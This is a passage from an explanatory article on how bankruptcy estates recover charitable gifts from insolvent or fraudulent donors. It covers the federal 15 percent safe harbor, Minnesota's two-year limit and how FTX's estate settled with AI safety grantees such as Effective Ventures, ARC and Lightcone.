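- The donor was a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company.
- The donor gave cash or a financial instrument, such as shares. It isn't obvious that a gift of bitcoin is either.
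- The recipient was a government body or a charity of the usual tax-deductible kind.
- The gift came to no more than 15 percent of the donor's gross income for that year or, if it was larger, was consistent with the donor's practice in making charitable contributions.

The safe harbor protects a charity only against claims of constructive fraud. If the estate proves that the donor meant to cheat creditors, the charity cannot use it, however small the gift. A matching change to section 544(b) extends the protection to constructive-fraud claims that the estate brings under state law.

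If a donor with a gross income of $1,000,000 gives a group $200,000 in a year, the gift is $50,000 over the $150,000 limit. Under the Tenth Circuit's decision in *In re McGough* (2013), the whole $200,000 is at risk, not just the $50,000 excess.

Scott and Lisa McGough gave the Word of Life Christian Center, a church in Colorado, $3,478 in 2008 and $1,280 in 2009, and filed for bankruptcy on the last day of 2009. The bankruptcy judge compared each year's total gifts with 15 percent of the couple's taxable income, which was only $6,800 in 2008 and $7,487 in 2009. He let the trustee recover only the excess, $2,614.95 in total, and the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel agreed. The Tenth Circuit reversed. It read the statute's phrase "in any case in which" to mean "if", so the trustee can recover all of a year's gifts when their total exceeds 15 percent, and none of them otherwise. The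 2009 gifts were about $157 over the limit, so the trustee could seek the entire $1,280.

The church called this absurd, since a single cent too much could cost a charity the whole gift. The judges replied that donors who regularly give more than 15 percent have the consistent-practice clause to protect them, and that a charity unhappy with the rule should ask Congress to change it. For the donor with a $1,000,000 income, the two readings work out as follows:

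| Gifts in the year | Donor's record | At risk if only the excess counts | At risk under McGough |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Any | Nothing | Nothing |
| $150,001 | Small gifts in earlier years | $1 | $150,001 |
| $200,000 | Small gifts in earlier years | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000 | About 20 percent of income every year | Nothing | Nothing |

A charity can rarely check any of this when the gift arrives. It doesn't know the donor's income, and the way a court defines income can decide the case. The McGoughs also received more than $22,000 a year in social security. If the bankruptcy judge had counted it, 15 percent of their income would have been over $4,300 in each year, and every gift would have been safe. The charity also doesn't know what else the donor gave away. The House of Representatives' report on the act refers to a donor's total gifts over the year, and the federal appeals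 court in New York adopted that approach in 2006. In McGough every gift at issue went to the same church, but if a court added in gifts to other charities, a group that had received $50,000 could lose it because the donor gave $150,000 elsewhere.

The safe harbor would be a poor fit for some AI safety donors. A founder with a $200,000 salary and $100 million in shares would have a limit of $30,000, unless a court counted gains on the shares as income. Newly rich donors also tend to lack a record of large gifts, so the consistent-practice clause would not protect gifts from their first years of giving, when the amounts may be largest. The Tenth Circuit did not specify how many years make a practice, or how closely a new gift must match earlier ones.

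FTX's grants fell outside the safe harbor because they came from company bank accounts. Section 548(a)(2) protects an insolvent individual's gift of a seventh of their income, but no gift from a company, however small. A personal cheque from Bankman-Fried might have met the natural-person condition, but the estate would have alleged actual fraud and argued that the money was really the companies'. Laycock had told Congress that innocent churches would still have to repay in cases of actual fraud, and that such cases were rare. Religious recipients, unlike secular research groups, can also try the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, on which the courts have split, according to the lawyer Kathy Bazoian Phelps (2012).

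### Regrants, foundations and mere conduits

Money often reaches a small AI safety project through an intermediary, such as a regrantor or a donor's private foundation. Under section 550(b), the estate cannot recover from a later recipient that took the money for value, in good faith and without knowing that a court could undo the original payment. It also cannot recover from anyone who then receives the money from that recipient in good faith. Unlike section 548(c), this defence does not require the value to have reached the bankrupt company.

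Whether someone can keep money from a tainted grant depends on whether they gave something in exchange for it. If a group uses the grant to pay a researcher, the researcher can keep the salary because they worked for it, and their landlord can keep any rent paid from it. A student who received a no-strings stipend from the same group gave nothing in exchange and could have to repay it.

Several churches tested this defence after the collapse of Health Diagnostic Laboratory, a blood-testing company in Virginia. The company had paid more than $220 million in commissions to a marketing firm, BlueWave, under an agreement that broke federal anti-kickback law. BlueWave's owners then gave some of the money away. One of them, Robert Bradford Johnson, gave several million dollars to about 100 churches in northern Alabama and was known for handing over $50,000 in church parking lots, according to a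 news story on the website of Dagg Law. The laboratory filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Its trustee, Richard Arrowsmith, won a judgment for the commissions, then sued the churches as later recipients of the money.

First United Methodist Church in Centre, Alabama, argued in 2023 that the emotional rewards of giving counted as value Johnson had received for his gifts. The bankruptcy judge disagreed, and the church had to pay $569,435, according to Meaden & Moore's *Church ordered to return more than $500,000 in donations*. *Arrowsmith v. Christian Life Assembly of Columbia* (2024), a later opinion from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, gives the judge's reason: "Positive, altruistic feelings are not value." Value has to be a measurable economic benefit.

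The 2024 case concerned two South Carolina churches that had received gifts from BlueWave's other owner, Floyd Calhoun Dent. They relied on the charitable safe harbor, since Dent was a natural person. The judge refused to apply it because Congress had added the safe harbor to sections 544 and 548, which decide whether a court can undo the original payment, but had not changed section 550. The original payment was not a gift and went to BlueWave, and the churches only received some of the money later. Arrowsmith and Falabella, the trustee and one of his lawyers, have a stake in the argument and think Congress knew of such cases and chose not to cover them. Kevin Funk, who defended another of the churches, told MinistryWatch that the suits were "the most egregious injustice" he had seen in 20 years of practice.

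A small research group could easily be in the churches' position. If an FTX company paid a foundation that was not itself bankrupt, and the foundation gave the group a grant, the group would be a later recipient that had given nothing of value in exchange. The foundation's solvency would help the group in practice, because the estate can collect the money only once and might prefer to sue the foundation. The extra transfer also makes the money harder to trace. Dent gave the two churches $1,355,900 and $375,876, but Arrowsmith claimed to have traced only $1,149,900 and $238,512 to the laboratory, or about 85 and 63 percent. Such tracing requires forensic accountants, whom few estates can afford.

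Later recipients may also wait longer to find out whether they can keep the money. The one-year limit on suing them runs from the ruling against the original payment, which may come long after the bankruptcy begins. Arrowsmith's judgment against BlueWave became final in October 2021, and the following April he sued one of the churches over gifts that had begun in November 2011. In January 2025, almost ten years after the laboratory's bankruptcy petition, his lawyers were still filing notice of a subpoena in a suit against another Methodist church, according to the docket at PacerMonitor (2022).

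A party that only passed money along may escape liability as a mere conduit. The bankruptcy court in Virginia asks whether the party had legal "dominion and control" over the money and was able to use that power. A regrantor that decides which projects to fund has such control, even if it has paid out every dollar, while a bank that processes a wire transfer does not. Someone who only recommended grants, which the funder then paid from its own account, never received the money.

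Fiscal sponsors, the charities that hold money for projects with no legal status of their own, would struggle to argue that they are conduits. They normally accept legal control of each gift, partly so that donors can claim a tax deduction. A sponsor would therefore face the estate's claim first, even if it had passed the whole grant to a project. If a court accepted that the sponsor was a conduit, the project would be the initial recipient instead.

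### State laws that shield charities

Posner's suggestion that charities should go to the legislature worked in Minnesota. By the spring of 2012, Kelley had filed more than 200 clawback suits over Petters's $3.65 billion Ponzi scheme, which had failed in 2008, according to Twin Cities Business' *New Law Limits Charities' Liability in Clawback Suits*. Some were against charities, including a counselling programme from which he sought more than $2.3 million. That April the governor signed a law that cut the period for recovering charitable gifts from six years to two. The law also applied to existing claims, including lawsuits already under way.

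Under the current text of the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), a charitable gift made more than two years before the suit does not count as a transfer, so no creditor can undo it under the state's act, even with proof that the donor meant to defraud. Newer gifts remain open to claims of actual fraud, but a version of the 15 percent rule protects many of them from claims of constructive fraud. Minnesota's version isn't limited to natural persons, so it seems to cover gifts by companies, which the federal safe harbor leaves out.

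The College of St. Benedict, a Catholic college in Minnesota, was among the first to benefit from the new time limit. Petters had pledged it $3 million in 2003 and paid $2 million through his family foundation, and in return the college agreed to name an auditorium after his parents. Kelley sued for the $2 million in 2012, and that October a federal judge ruled that the time limit barred the claim. The judge also held that Kelley had no standing to sue under a federal debt-collection statute, according to Nonprofit Issues' *Receiver Can't Collect Gift Given As Part Of Ponzi Scheme*. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that only the United States can sue under that statute.

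State legislators cannot shorten the two-year period in section 548, so a trustee can still try to recover gifts made shortly before a bankruptcy. One Petters judge noted that when a bankruptcy trustee sues under the Minnesota act, the two years run back from the petition date. For gifts in Minnesota, the state period is therefore no longer than the federal one, and the trustee gains little by suing under state law. The state protection also helps a charity less when the donor was in another state, because the 2014 model act applies the law of the place where the donor was located.

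The statute protects contributions but not returns on investments. In *Kelley v. Opportunity Fin., LLC* (2015), in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Minnesota, three foundations argued that the statute protected money they had received from Petters's company. Investors in the scheme had given the foundations the company's promissory notes, which are written promises to repay a loan with interest, and the company had then paid the notes. One $2 million note carried 60 percent annual interest. Nonprofit Issues' *Ponzi scheme trustee may pursue charities* reported that Kelley argued the payments were investment returns and that the judge refused to dismiss his claims. A charity that accepts a donor's stake in someone else's company can thus face a clawback if that company turns out to be a fraud, even if the donor was honest.

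Other states have given charities less protection. Florida's statute repeats the federal safe harbor's wording, according to the lawyers Payne and St. Amand, and in 2012 its legislators were considering a two-year limit like Minnesota's.

Non-profits had campaigned for the change. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Reduced Fraud Clawback Impacts* calls it impractical to ask for money back years after an organisation accepted it in good faith. Emily Chan, a lawyer who advises non-profits, adds that many charities have little or nothing in reserve and that their usual checks on donors would not expose a Ponzi scheme. A charity, unlike a fraudster's relatives, must also use its assets for the public good. The judge in the 2015 case was also concerned that a charity may have to repay an old gift with new donors' money and could lose their trust as a result.

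The argument for the victims is that a shorter time limit leaves less money for them. Prosecutors told the court that sentenced Petters that his victims included elderly, sick and disabled people, and some of the charities are far richer than the people whose money they received. Fraudsters also have a reason to favour charities, which the judge called a "luster factor": a prominent gift makes the business look successful and can attract new investors. A shield for charities would therefore protect one of the expenses that kept the fraud going.

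Minnesota's two-year rule suits a small ministry that spent its gift on a single project, but it is harder to justify for a university with an endowment, which could repay a ten-year-old gift without closing a programme. Legislators could have made the protection depend on whether the charity still had the money or could afford to return it. The fixed period they chose is easier to apply and lets a charity know when it is safe, but it ignores how much the charity or the people seeking the money need it.

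### Claiming as a creditor after repaying

A charity that has to repay can ask for a share of what the estate distributes. Section 502(h) of the Bankruptcy Code treats a claim that arises from the estate's recovery of property as if it had existed before the petition date. The usual claimant is a supplier that was paid what it was owed shortly before the bankruptcy. If the supplier has to return a $100,000 payment as a preference, it is owed $100,000 again. It gets $40,000 if the estate pays creditors 40 cents on the dollar.

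Lawyers disagree about whether a charity that repaid a gift has any such claim. The charity can argue that the estate's recovery left it $400,000 poorer and that section 502(h) makes no exception for donees. The estate can reply that undoing a payment returns both sides to their earlier positions, when the charity was owed nothing. What Posner wrote about Douglas's former wife in Scholes supports the estate. He said that if she had to return everything, her claims against Douglas would join those of the other creditors, but only to the extent that she had given something for them. Scholes was a receivership case under Illinois law, so it does not bind a bankruptcy court. A charity with a binding pledge has a better case, because returning an instalment would revive the donor's unpaid promise, unless the court had also undone the pledge.

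This dispute matters little when an estate pays creditors a few cents on the dollar. But if the estate expects to pay them in full, a charity that returned $400,000 and won its claim would get all of it back, and the estate would have spent money on lawyers for nothing. A charity could use that in negotiations. But judges might reject the claim for the same reason, since otherwise an estate with enough to pay everyone could never gain by recovering gifts. A charity that resists also faces section 502(d), which requires the court to disallow any claim it has, including one for unpaid pledges, until it repays what it owes the estate.

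### Does recovery still benefit the estate when creditors are paid in full?

Section 550(a) allows the trustee to recover a payment only "for the benefit of the estate". If every creditor is going to be paid, a charity can argue that any money it returned would go to the company's shareholders, who in a fraud may include the fraudster. Scholes gives this argument some support. Douglas's companies had taken part in the fraud, and the charities objected that the companies should not be able to sue over it. Posner let the receiver sue because Douglas no longer controlled the companies and the money would go to innocent investors. That reasoning would not apply if the money were going back to the wrongdoer.

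The estate can answer that section 550 is meant to restore it to the financial condition it would have had without the transfer, as the judge in the Virginia church cases described it. On that view, it doesn't matter who is paid from the estate. The estate can also argue that shareholders may be victims too, as FTX's outside investors were. It can dispute that creditors have been paid in full, because the Code values their claims as of the petition date. A customer who had one bitcoin on an exchange is owed its dollar price on that day, even if it is worth several times as much when the customer is paid. Creditors may also want interest for the wait.

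Timing also weakens the charity's position. The estate's two-year deadline for suing often arrives before anyone knows how much creditors will receive, so the charity cannot yet prove that there will be a surplus. The argument is more useful to a charity that is still negotiating late in the case, when the estate's own forecasts show that it will have enough to pay creditors.

### How the mass cases ended

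Most charities settle before a court rules on their defences. In the Petters case, Kelley and his colleagues collected more than $13.3 million from 55 out-of-court settlements with recipients of contributions, the Star Tribune reported. St. John's University in Minnesota returned its full $2 million, Miami University in Ohio $5 million and Rollins College in Florida $900,000. By 2015 only three charities were still defendants in the bankruptcy suits.

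St. Benedict also settled, although it had won. Kelley appealed, and after mediation the college agreed to pay $600,000, or 30 percent of the gift, in two instalments, according to Twin Cities Business' *St. Ben's Settles Petters Clawback; Legal Costs Mounting*. Kelley said the deal spared the estate the risk, cost and delay of further litigation. In about ten days that June, law and accounting firms working on the Petters cases asked the court to approve some $3.5 million in fees. The dozens of Alabama churches that were defendants had less room to bargain. Funk said they felt obliged to settle after the Centre church lost, because it had the best facts.

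In two earlier mass cases, the charities were investors. The Foundation for New Era Philanthropy, in Pennsylvania, told charities in the early 1990s that anonymous donors would double any money they left with it for a few months. The donors did not exist, and New Era paid early participants with later ones' deposits until it collapsed in 1995. Many of the charities that had profited agreed to return money to help those that had lost their deposits. Hadassah, an American Jewish women's organisation, had withdrawn more from Bernard Madoff's investment firm than it had put in. The Madoff trustee, Irving Picard, pursued charities for such profits, as Chan describes, and in 2010 Hadassah agreed in a settlement to repay part of its gains.

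An investor in a Ponzi scheme has a stronger defence than a charity that received a gift from one. Courts generally let an innocent investor keep withdrawals up to the amount it invested, because it gave value for them. In Scholes, the receiver sought only the investor's profit. Hadassah and the New Era charities, which had invested, could therefore negotiate over their gains alone. A charity that received a gift invested nothing, so the estate can begin by demanding the full amount.

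## What did AI safety groups funded by FTX have to repay?

The AI safety groups whose outcomes are public returned between roughly 40 percent and all of what FTX paid them in 2022. None did so because of a court ruling against it. Lightcone Infrastructure, the only one that fought a lawsuit, returned the smallest share, but its legal fees came to about a third of what it returned, and it had to borrow against its future grants.

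### How the estate chose its targets

In March 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner to review the investigations into FTX. The examiner's report, published that May, describes how the estate sought to recover money from charities. Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's lead law firm, began with the largest of the roughly 1,200 donations, then moved on to the next-largest group. A second firm, Landis Rath & Cobb, helped to collect the smaller ones. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, quoted the passage for grantees who did not yet know whether the estate would pursue them.

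The estate had collected $70 million without a lawsuit, a little over a third of the $190 million that FTX gave to explicitly philanthropic causes, according to Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*. If the examiner's $70 million total includes the $26.8 million from Effective Ventures, the other 50 or so non-profits returned an average of less than $900,000 each. That average is still several times the typical AI grant from the Future Fund's outside grantmakers, which was under $200,000.

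The estate thought the smallest gifts were not worth pursuing, which made sense given legal fees. Senior bankruptcy lawyers charged around $2,000 an hour, so a $50,000 grant would have paid for 25 hours of one lawyer's time. Still, Open Philanthropy knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money back. A letter costs almost nothing to send, and some recipients will pay. Since neither firm had published a cutoff, someone with a $40,000 grant could not tell whether a lawsuit was likely. Open Philanthropy suggested that such people show the examiner's finding to their bankruptcy lawyers. It also told readers to assume that FTX's lawyers would see anything they wrote in reply. The blogger behind Aceso Under Glass, who had a small grant, heard nothing more from the estate before its deadline to sue passed.

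The FTX estate had to file settlements on the public court docket only if they exceeded a certain size, so most of the outcomes outsiders can check are either very large or ones a charity chose to describe. The charities that described theirs may not be typical.

### Groups that gave everything back

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, made the largest repayment on record. The charities were the legal home of several effective altruism projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. In late 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, all the money the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The American charity paid $22.54 million and the British one paid $4,246,503.

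Most of the American money was for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and about $750,000 was for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants for AI safety work. A reader of the court papers gave these details in reply to a forum post by Habryka, the head of Lightcone, who was then facing a claim himself.

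In return for Effective Ventures paying in full, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American body had also received in 2018 and 2019, nearly all of it in 2018. That claim was weak. Some or all of the 2018 payments were made more than four years before FTX filed for bankruptcy, which put them outside the usual state lookback period, and it would have been much harder to show that Alameda was insolvent in 2018 than in 2022. Because the IRS was claiming $8 billion from FTX, the estate might have tried to use the longer lookback period available to tax authorities, but not every court allows this. The estate also agreed to stop demanding documents from the American body, though it kept the right to demand them from the British one.

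Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. The firm held dozens of interviews and read through tens of thousands of documents and messages, but nothing it found suggested that people at the charities had known of the fraud. This made little difference to how much they had to repay, because acting in good faith is not enough on its own to let a recipient keep a gift.

The settlement money came partly from unspent FTX grants and partly from funds whose original donors knew the money would go to the estate and supported this. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was the main donor. The charities promised that no new donations would go towards the settlement, which mattered because the Centre for Effective Altruism was raising money at the time.

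The regrantees of Effective Ventures also benefited. An estate can collect the same money only once, so a full repayment by Effective Ventures should have ended the matter for them. When the estate asked the judge to approve the American settlement, its lawyers told him that suing many of the smaller regrantees would not have been worth the cost and that some might have had extra defences.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group doing theoretical AI safety research, had an easier decision because it had not spent most of the $1.25 million it received from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022, and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), published soon after the collapse, ARC promised to set the money aside and return it once it was clear how to do so responsibly, but said it might reconsider if customers and creditors were "unexpectedly made whole".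 By early 2024 the estate was telling the court that it aimed to pay customers in full, but ARC still returned the grant that year, minus its legal and administrative expenses.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers working on threats to humanity's survival, also returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings with the estate. BERI publicized its account of the process on the Effective Altruism Forum because many readers there had also taken FTX money and might face the same demands.

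Stanford University is a useful comparison from outside the field. With its endowment, it could hardly have claimed that it couldn't afford to return its gifts from FTX. It also had an awkward connection to the case, because Bankman-Fried's father, Joseph Bankman, was a professor at its law school. In September 2023 the estate sued both of his parents, accusing them of siphoning millions of dollars for themselves and their "chosen pet causes" (FTX, 2023). Their lawyers called the allegations "completely false", according to Pollard and Randles (2023), whose report that month also covered Stanford's decision to return the gifts. The gifts would have stayed in the news for as long as the university kept them.

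### A shared bill and an unknown outcome

GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, received a $1.5 million FTX grant indirectly, through another non-profit called the New Venture Fund, and passed it on to its top charities in May 2022. Any of these organizations could therefore have faced a claim. According to GiveWell, the estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half the grant, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell agreed and paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024.

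If the New Venture Fund paid the same amount, the estate recovered $1.25 million of the $1.5 million, or 83 percent. GiveWell's payment protected the charities at the end of the chain, which had presumably already spent the money on health programmes. An AI safety regrantor could protect the students and small projects it funds in the same way if it had reserves that donors had not restricted to other uses.

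The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, received much more. In October 2023 the estate asked the court to let it subpoena the center's contracts and payment records, saying that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the center in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The outcome is unclear. The estate is unlikely to have dropped the matter as too small, since the sum is larger than the one that led to the Lightcone lawsuit. A private settlement seems more likely, but nothing public confirms one.

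### The Lightcone lawsuit

Lightcone runs LessWrong, a discussion site where researchers publish a lot of AI safety work, and the related AI Alignment Forum. In 2022 its fiscal sponsor was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley non-profit that taught reasoning skills. Lightcone was not a separate charity, so FTX's grants to it legally went to CFAR. The FTX estate sent all its letters to CFAR and did not distinguish between the sponsor and the project.

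According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, the estate counted $4.9 million in total, made up of a $2 million grant in March 2022 and another 14 wire transfers, worth $2.9 million, up to that October. Habryka, however, said in forum comments during the suit that Lightcone had received around $4 million in grants and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mainly on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and a shared office for researchers.

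Most of the difference is a $1 million deposit. Lightcone was buying the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, to turn it into a conference venue, and FTX had placed the deposit with an escrow company, which holds money until a sale goes through. (Protos lists the deposit on top of the $4.9 million, but Habryka's figures make better sense if it is part of the total.) The estate described it as a loan that Lightcone had failed to repay, but Habryka said Lightcone had never owned the money. The sale closed on 4 November 2022 and the escrow company was due to return the deposit, but FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later. The escrow company then tried to reach FTX's North Dimension at its usual address, without success. Habryka said the escrow company still had the money in 2024, although he had tried to put it in touch with the estate.

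Lightcone could not afford to do what ARC did. It ran out of money after paying the last bills for renovating the hotel, which came due in early 2023, and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. Habryka asked his two largest funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts.

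The estate alleged that CFAR had ignored its messages for months in 2023 and replied only after the estate filed a motion for documents that October. Habryka admitted leaving some messages unanswered. He had spent months interviewing bankruptcy lawyers, and he recalled that all of them advised him to wait, because the estate might not yet be able to settle and would use whatever he told it against him. He later thought waiting had been a mistake. It is hard to say how much the silence hurt CFAR. The estate had already subpoenaed or threatened others, but ARC and GiveWell, which cooperated, got deals without a lawsuit.

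CFAR first went to court in November 2023, when it asked the judge to throw out the estate's subpoena. According to *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena* (Lever, 2023), CFAR argued that its donations had come from FTX's charitable foundation, which was not in bankruptcy. Even if a court had accepted this, CFAR would have been a later recipient that had given nothing of value for its grants. The estate could also reply that the foundation's grants came out of company bank accounts.

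Before the suit, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, or about 17.5% of the $4 million. Habryka said that this was more than the grant money Lightcone had not yet spent or committed when FTX collapsed, and that the estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer.

The estate sued on 13 May 2024. *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (PacerMonitor, 2024) lists five FTX companies as plaintiffs, including Alameda and North Dimension, and CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., Lightcone Rose Garden LLC and the FTX Foundation as defendants. The estate may have sued the foundation to cover both possible routes of the money. It probably added Lightcone Rose Garden LLC because of the hotel that shares its name. Lightcone had paid $16.5 million for the property and spent about $6 million renovating it, though with a large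 mortgage. There was little to recover from Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., which Habryka had set up to house future projects. He said it had done little more than receive $50 from him.

Every transfer in the complaint fell between 3 March and 3 October 2022, within nine months of FTX's petition date, so even Minnesota's two-year limit on recovering charitable gifts would not have blocked recovery. Habryka complained on the forum that bankruptcy law was "kind of broken" in its treatment of charities, and one reader replied that few workable reforms would protect a group in Lightcone's position. A lookback period short enough to exempt these payments would let the owners of a failing company give away its cash in the last few months before bankruptcy.

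In June the parties agreed to give the defendants more time to respond, and in July CFAR asked the judge to dismiss the suit as "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). The two sides had settled by November, when Habryka published *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal for Lightcone Infrastructure. He wrote that the settlement was $1.7 million, two and a half times his earlier offer. He described this as around half of what FTX had given Lightcone, though it is closer to 42 percent of the $4 million it received. Legal fees took another 15 percent, or about $600,000, and he wrote that the defence had used up most of his energy over the previous year.

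Lightcone did not have $1.7 million for the settlement, so Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, the parent of his grantmaking fund, paid it as an advance on later grants. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what the fund's evaluators recommend for Lightcone until the fund has withheld $1.29 million. He and Habryka agreed on that figure, rather than the full amount, as fairer after discussing how the settlement had come about, so about $410,000 was in effect a gift.

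A year later Lightcone was still repaying the advance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund agreed to match donations to Lightcone's next annual appeal, up to $2.6 million, at 12.5 percent instead of the 25 percent Lightcone had applied for. If Lightcone raised the full $2.6 million, it would receive $325,000 from the fund, and the other $325,000 that a 25 percent match would have provided would go towards the debt. Lightcone expected this to nearly clear the debt. It had spent FTX's money on its website and offices in 2022, and in 2026 it was paying part of that money back out of grants meant for new work.

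### What the sums reveal about bargaining

| Recipient | Received from FTX | Returned | How | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (UK and US) | $26.8M in 2022, about $2.7M earlier | $26.8M | Settlement, no lawsuit | Late 2023 |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25M | $1.25M less expenses | Voluntary return | 2024 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Not given | All of it | Settlement | Not given |
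| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5M | Not public | Estate sought a subpoena | October 2023 |
| Lightcone and CFAR | About $4M, plus a disputed $1M deposit | $1.7M | Settlement after a lawsuit | By November 2024 |
| GiveWell | $1.5M, through the New Venture Fund | $625,000 | Settlement, no lawsuit | May 2024 |
| Stanford University | Not given | Agreed to return its gifts | Voluntary return | September 2023 |

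Having spent the money is not a legal defence, but it affected the outcome. ARC still had most of its grant and could return it without cutting any work. Effective Ventures could use unspent FTX money for part of its repayment. Lightcone had spent its grants and had less than $1 million available, so a $4.9 million judgment might have brought the estate little more than a settlement would. Lightcone's discount may owe as much to this as to its legal arguments. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much each mattered, since the case settled only a few months after the motion to dismiss.

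Having already spent FTX's money gives a group little protection if it has other funds or loyal donors. GiveWell had passed on all of its $1.5 million but had unrestricted funds. Another group offered the estate $700,000, but the estate received $1.7 million because Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation put up the whole sum. Lawyers for a future estate will probably look at a charity's funders as well as its accounts.

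By its own figures, Lightcone spent about $2.3 million on its settlement and legal fees, $1.7 million less than if it had returned the full $4 million. A group that had received $1 million, settled for the same 42 percent and run up the same $600,000 in fees would have spent $1.02 million, slightly more than if it had returned the grant. A smaller case might be cheaper to defend, but not in proportion, because lawyers have to answer the complaint and go through the emails however small the grant. Groups with grants of several hundred thousand dollars were worse placed than the smallest grantees, because their grants were large enough to sue over but too small for even a successful defense to save them money.

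The FTX estate also stood to gain from avoiding court. It let ARC and GiveWell deduct their expenses, which reduced GiveWell's repayment by a sixth, and it dropped the older claims against Effective Ventures. A group that starts negotiating early can reasonably ask for similar terms, and for a release that covers anyone to whom it has regranted the money.

No court has to follow these settlements. A settlement binds only the parties who sign it, and a bankruptcy judge approves one if it is a reasonable deal for the creditors, without deciding who would have won. The amounts also reflect things a judge would ignore. Effective Ventures wanted the claim resolved so its projects could raise money, and its full repayment doesn't show that a court would have awarded the estate everything. Nor can a charity that received a gift from a company in the year before the company's bankruptcy count on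 repaying only 42 percent.

### After the deadline

The estate's two-year deadline to sue passed on 11 November 2024. If the estate had not sued a charity by then, and the charity had not signed a tolling agreement, the charity was largely safe from the bankruptcy case. The main exception is a group that received FTX money through someone else. If the estate wins a timely suit against the first recipient, it has up to a year after that to pursue the group.

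Like Lightcone, the Goodly Institute, which operates as Goodly Labs, contested a claim in court after the FTX estate sued it in 2024. The judge ruled on Goodly's motion to dismiss in the Delaware Bankruptcy Court's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026), dated 27 February. The ruling came more than 15 months after the deadline for new suits, although a motion to dismiss comes near the start of a lawsuit.

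The FTX Recovery Trust now pursues the estate's remaining claims on behalf of creditors, but it has given up some large ones. In July 2025 it agreed to end six suits over about $28.75 million in political donations (Wittenberg, 2025, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*). That month it also sued AZA Finance, an African financial technology company, for $50 million, but it dropped the case in December (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *FTX Trust Ends $50 Million Suit Against African Fintech Firm*).

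The trust also dropped its largest late claim. In September 2025 it sued Genesis Digital, a bitcoin mining company, for $1.15 billion that it said Bankman-Fried had fraudulently transferred, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Sues Crypto Miner Genesis Digital Over $1.15 Billion* (2025). The suit came ten months after the deadline, so the company may have signed a tolling agreement, or the trust may have thought it could argue for extra time. The trust abandoned the suit on 15 June 2026, and its lawyers did not immediately respond when asked why, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026).

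The trust has fought harder over a much smaller sum. Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a former trader whom Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's charitable giving, was owed a bonus and wanted $650,000 of it to go to a non-profit with ties to effective altruism. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025) reported that he called the trust's opposition a "vendetta" and asked the judge to impose sanctions. The trust replied that he was using the motion to deter it from pursuing its claims over the donation (Perera, 2025, *FTX Trust Fights To Claw Back $650K Charity Donation*).

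Rheingans-Yoo won in January 2026. He had a much stronger defense than a charity that had simply received a gift, because a bonus is pay for work. Within days, the trust gave notice that it would appeal to a federal district court (Bloomberg Law, *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay*, 2026).

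## Can prosecutors, victims or regulators also demand the money?

A release from a bankruptcy estate covers only the estate's own claims. Prosecutors can still seek the grant as proceeds of crime, victims can sometimes sue in their own names, and a regulator can open an inquiry. In the FTX case, prosecutors publicly asked for the money back within five weeks of the bankruptcy.

### Forfeiture

Prosecutors can seek forfeiture of a gift without proving that the donor was insolvent. Under 21 U.S.C. § 853(c), the United States becomes the owner of criminal proceeds at the moment of the crime. Congress wrote the section for drug cases, and other statutes extend it to fraud. On this theory, a fraudster who makes a grant is giving away the government's money. The recipient can keep it only by proving that they bought it for value and had no reasonable cause to believe it was subject to forfeiture.

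A recipient cannot assert its claim to the money at the donor's trial and has to petition the court in a separate proceeding. According to an appeals court opinion on FindLaw, the petition can succeed only if the petitioner had a better right to the property than the defendant when the crime took place, or bought it in good faith. A charity that received the money as a gift normally meets neither condition. In *United States of America v. Lawrence W. Lavin* (1991), the Third Circuit ruled that even one embezzlement victim was not a good-faith purchaser.

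The government can also bring a civil forfeiture case against the property itself, without convicting anyone. Federal law protects an "innocent owner" (18 U.S.C. § 983(d)), but here too, someone who acquired the property after the crime qualifies only if they paid for it. Congress made a narrow exception for some spouses and dependents who would otherwise lose their homes, but not for charities.

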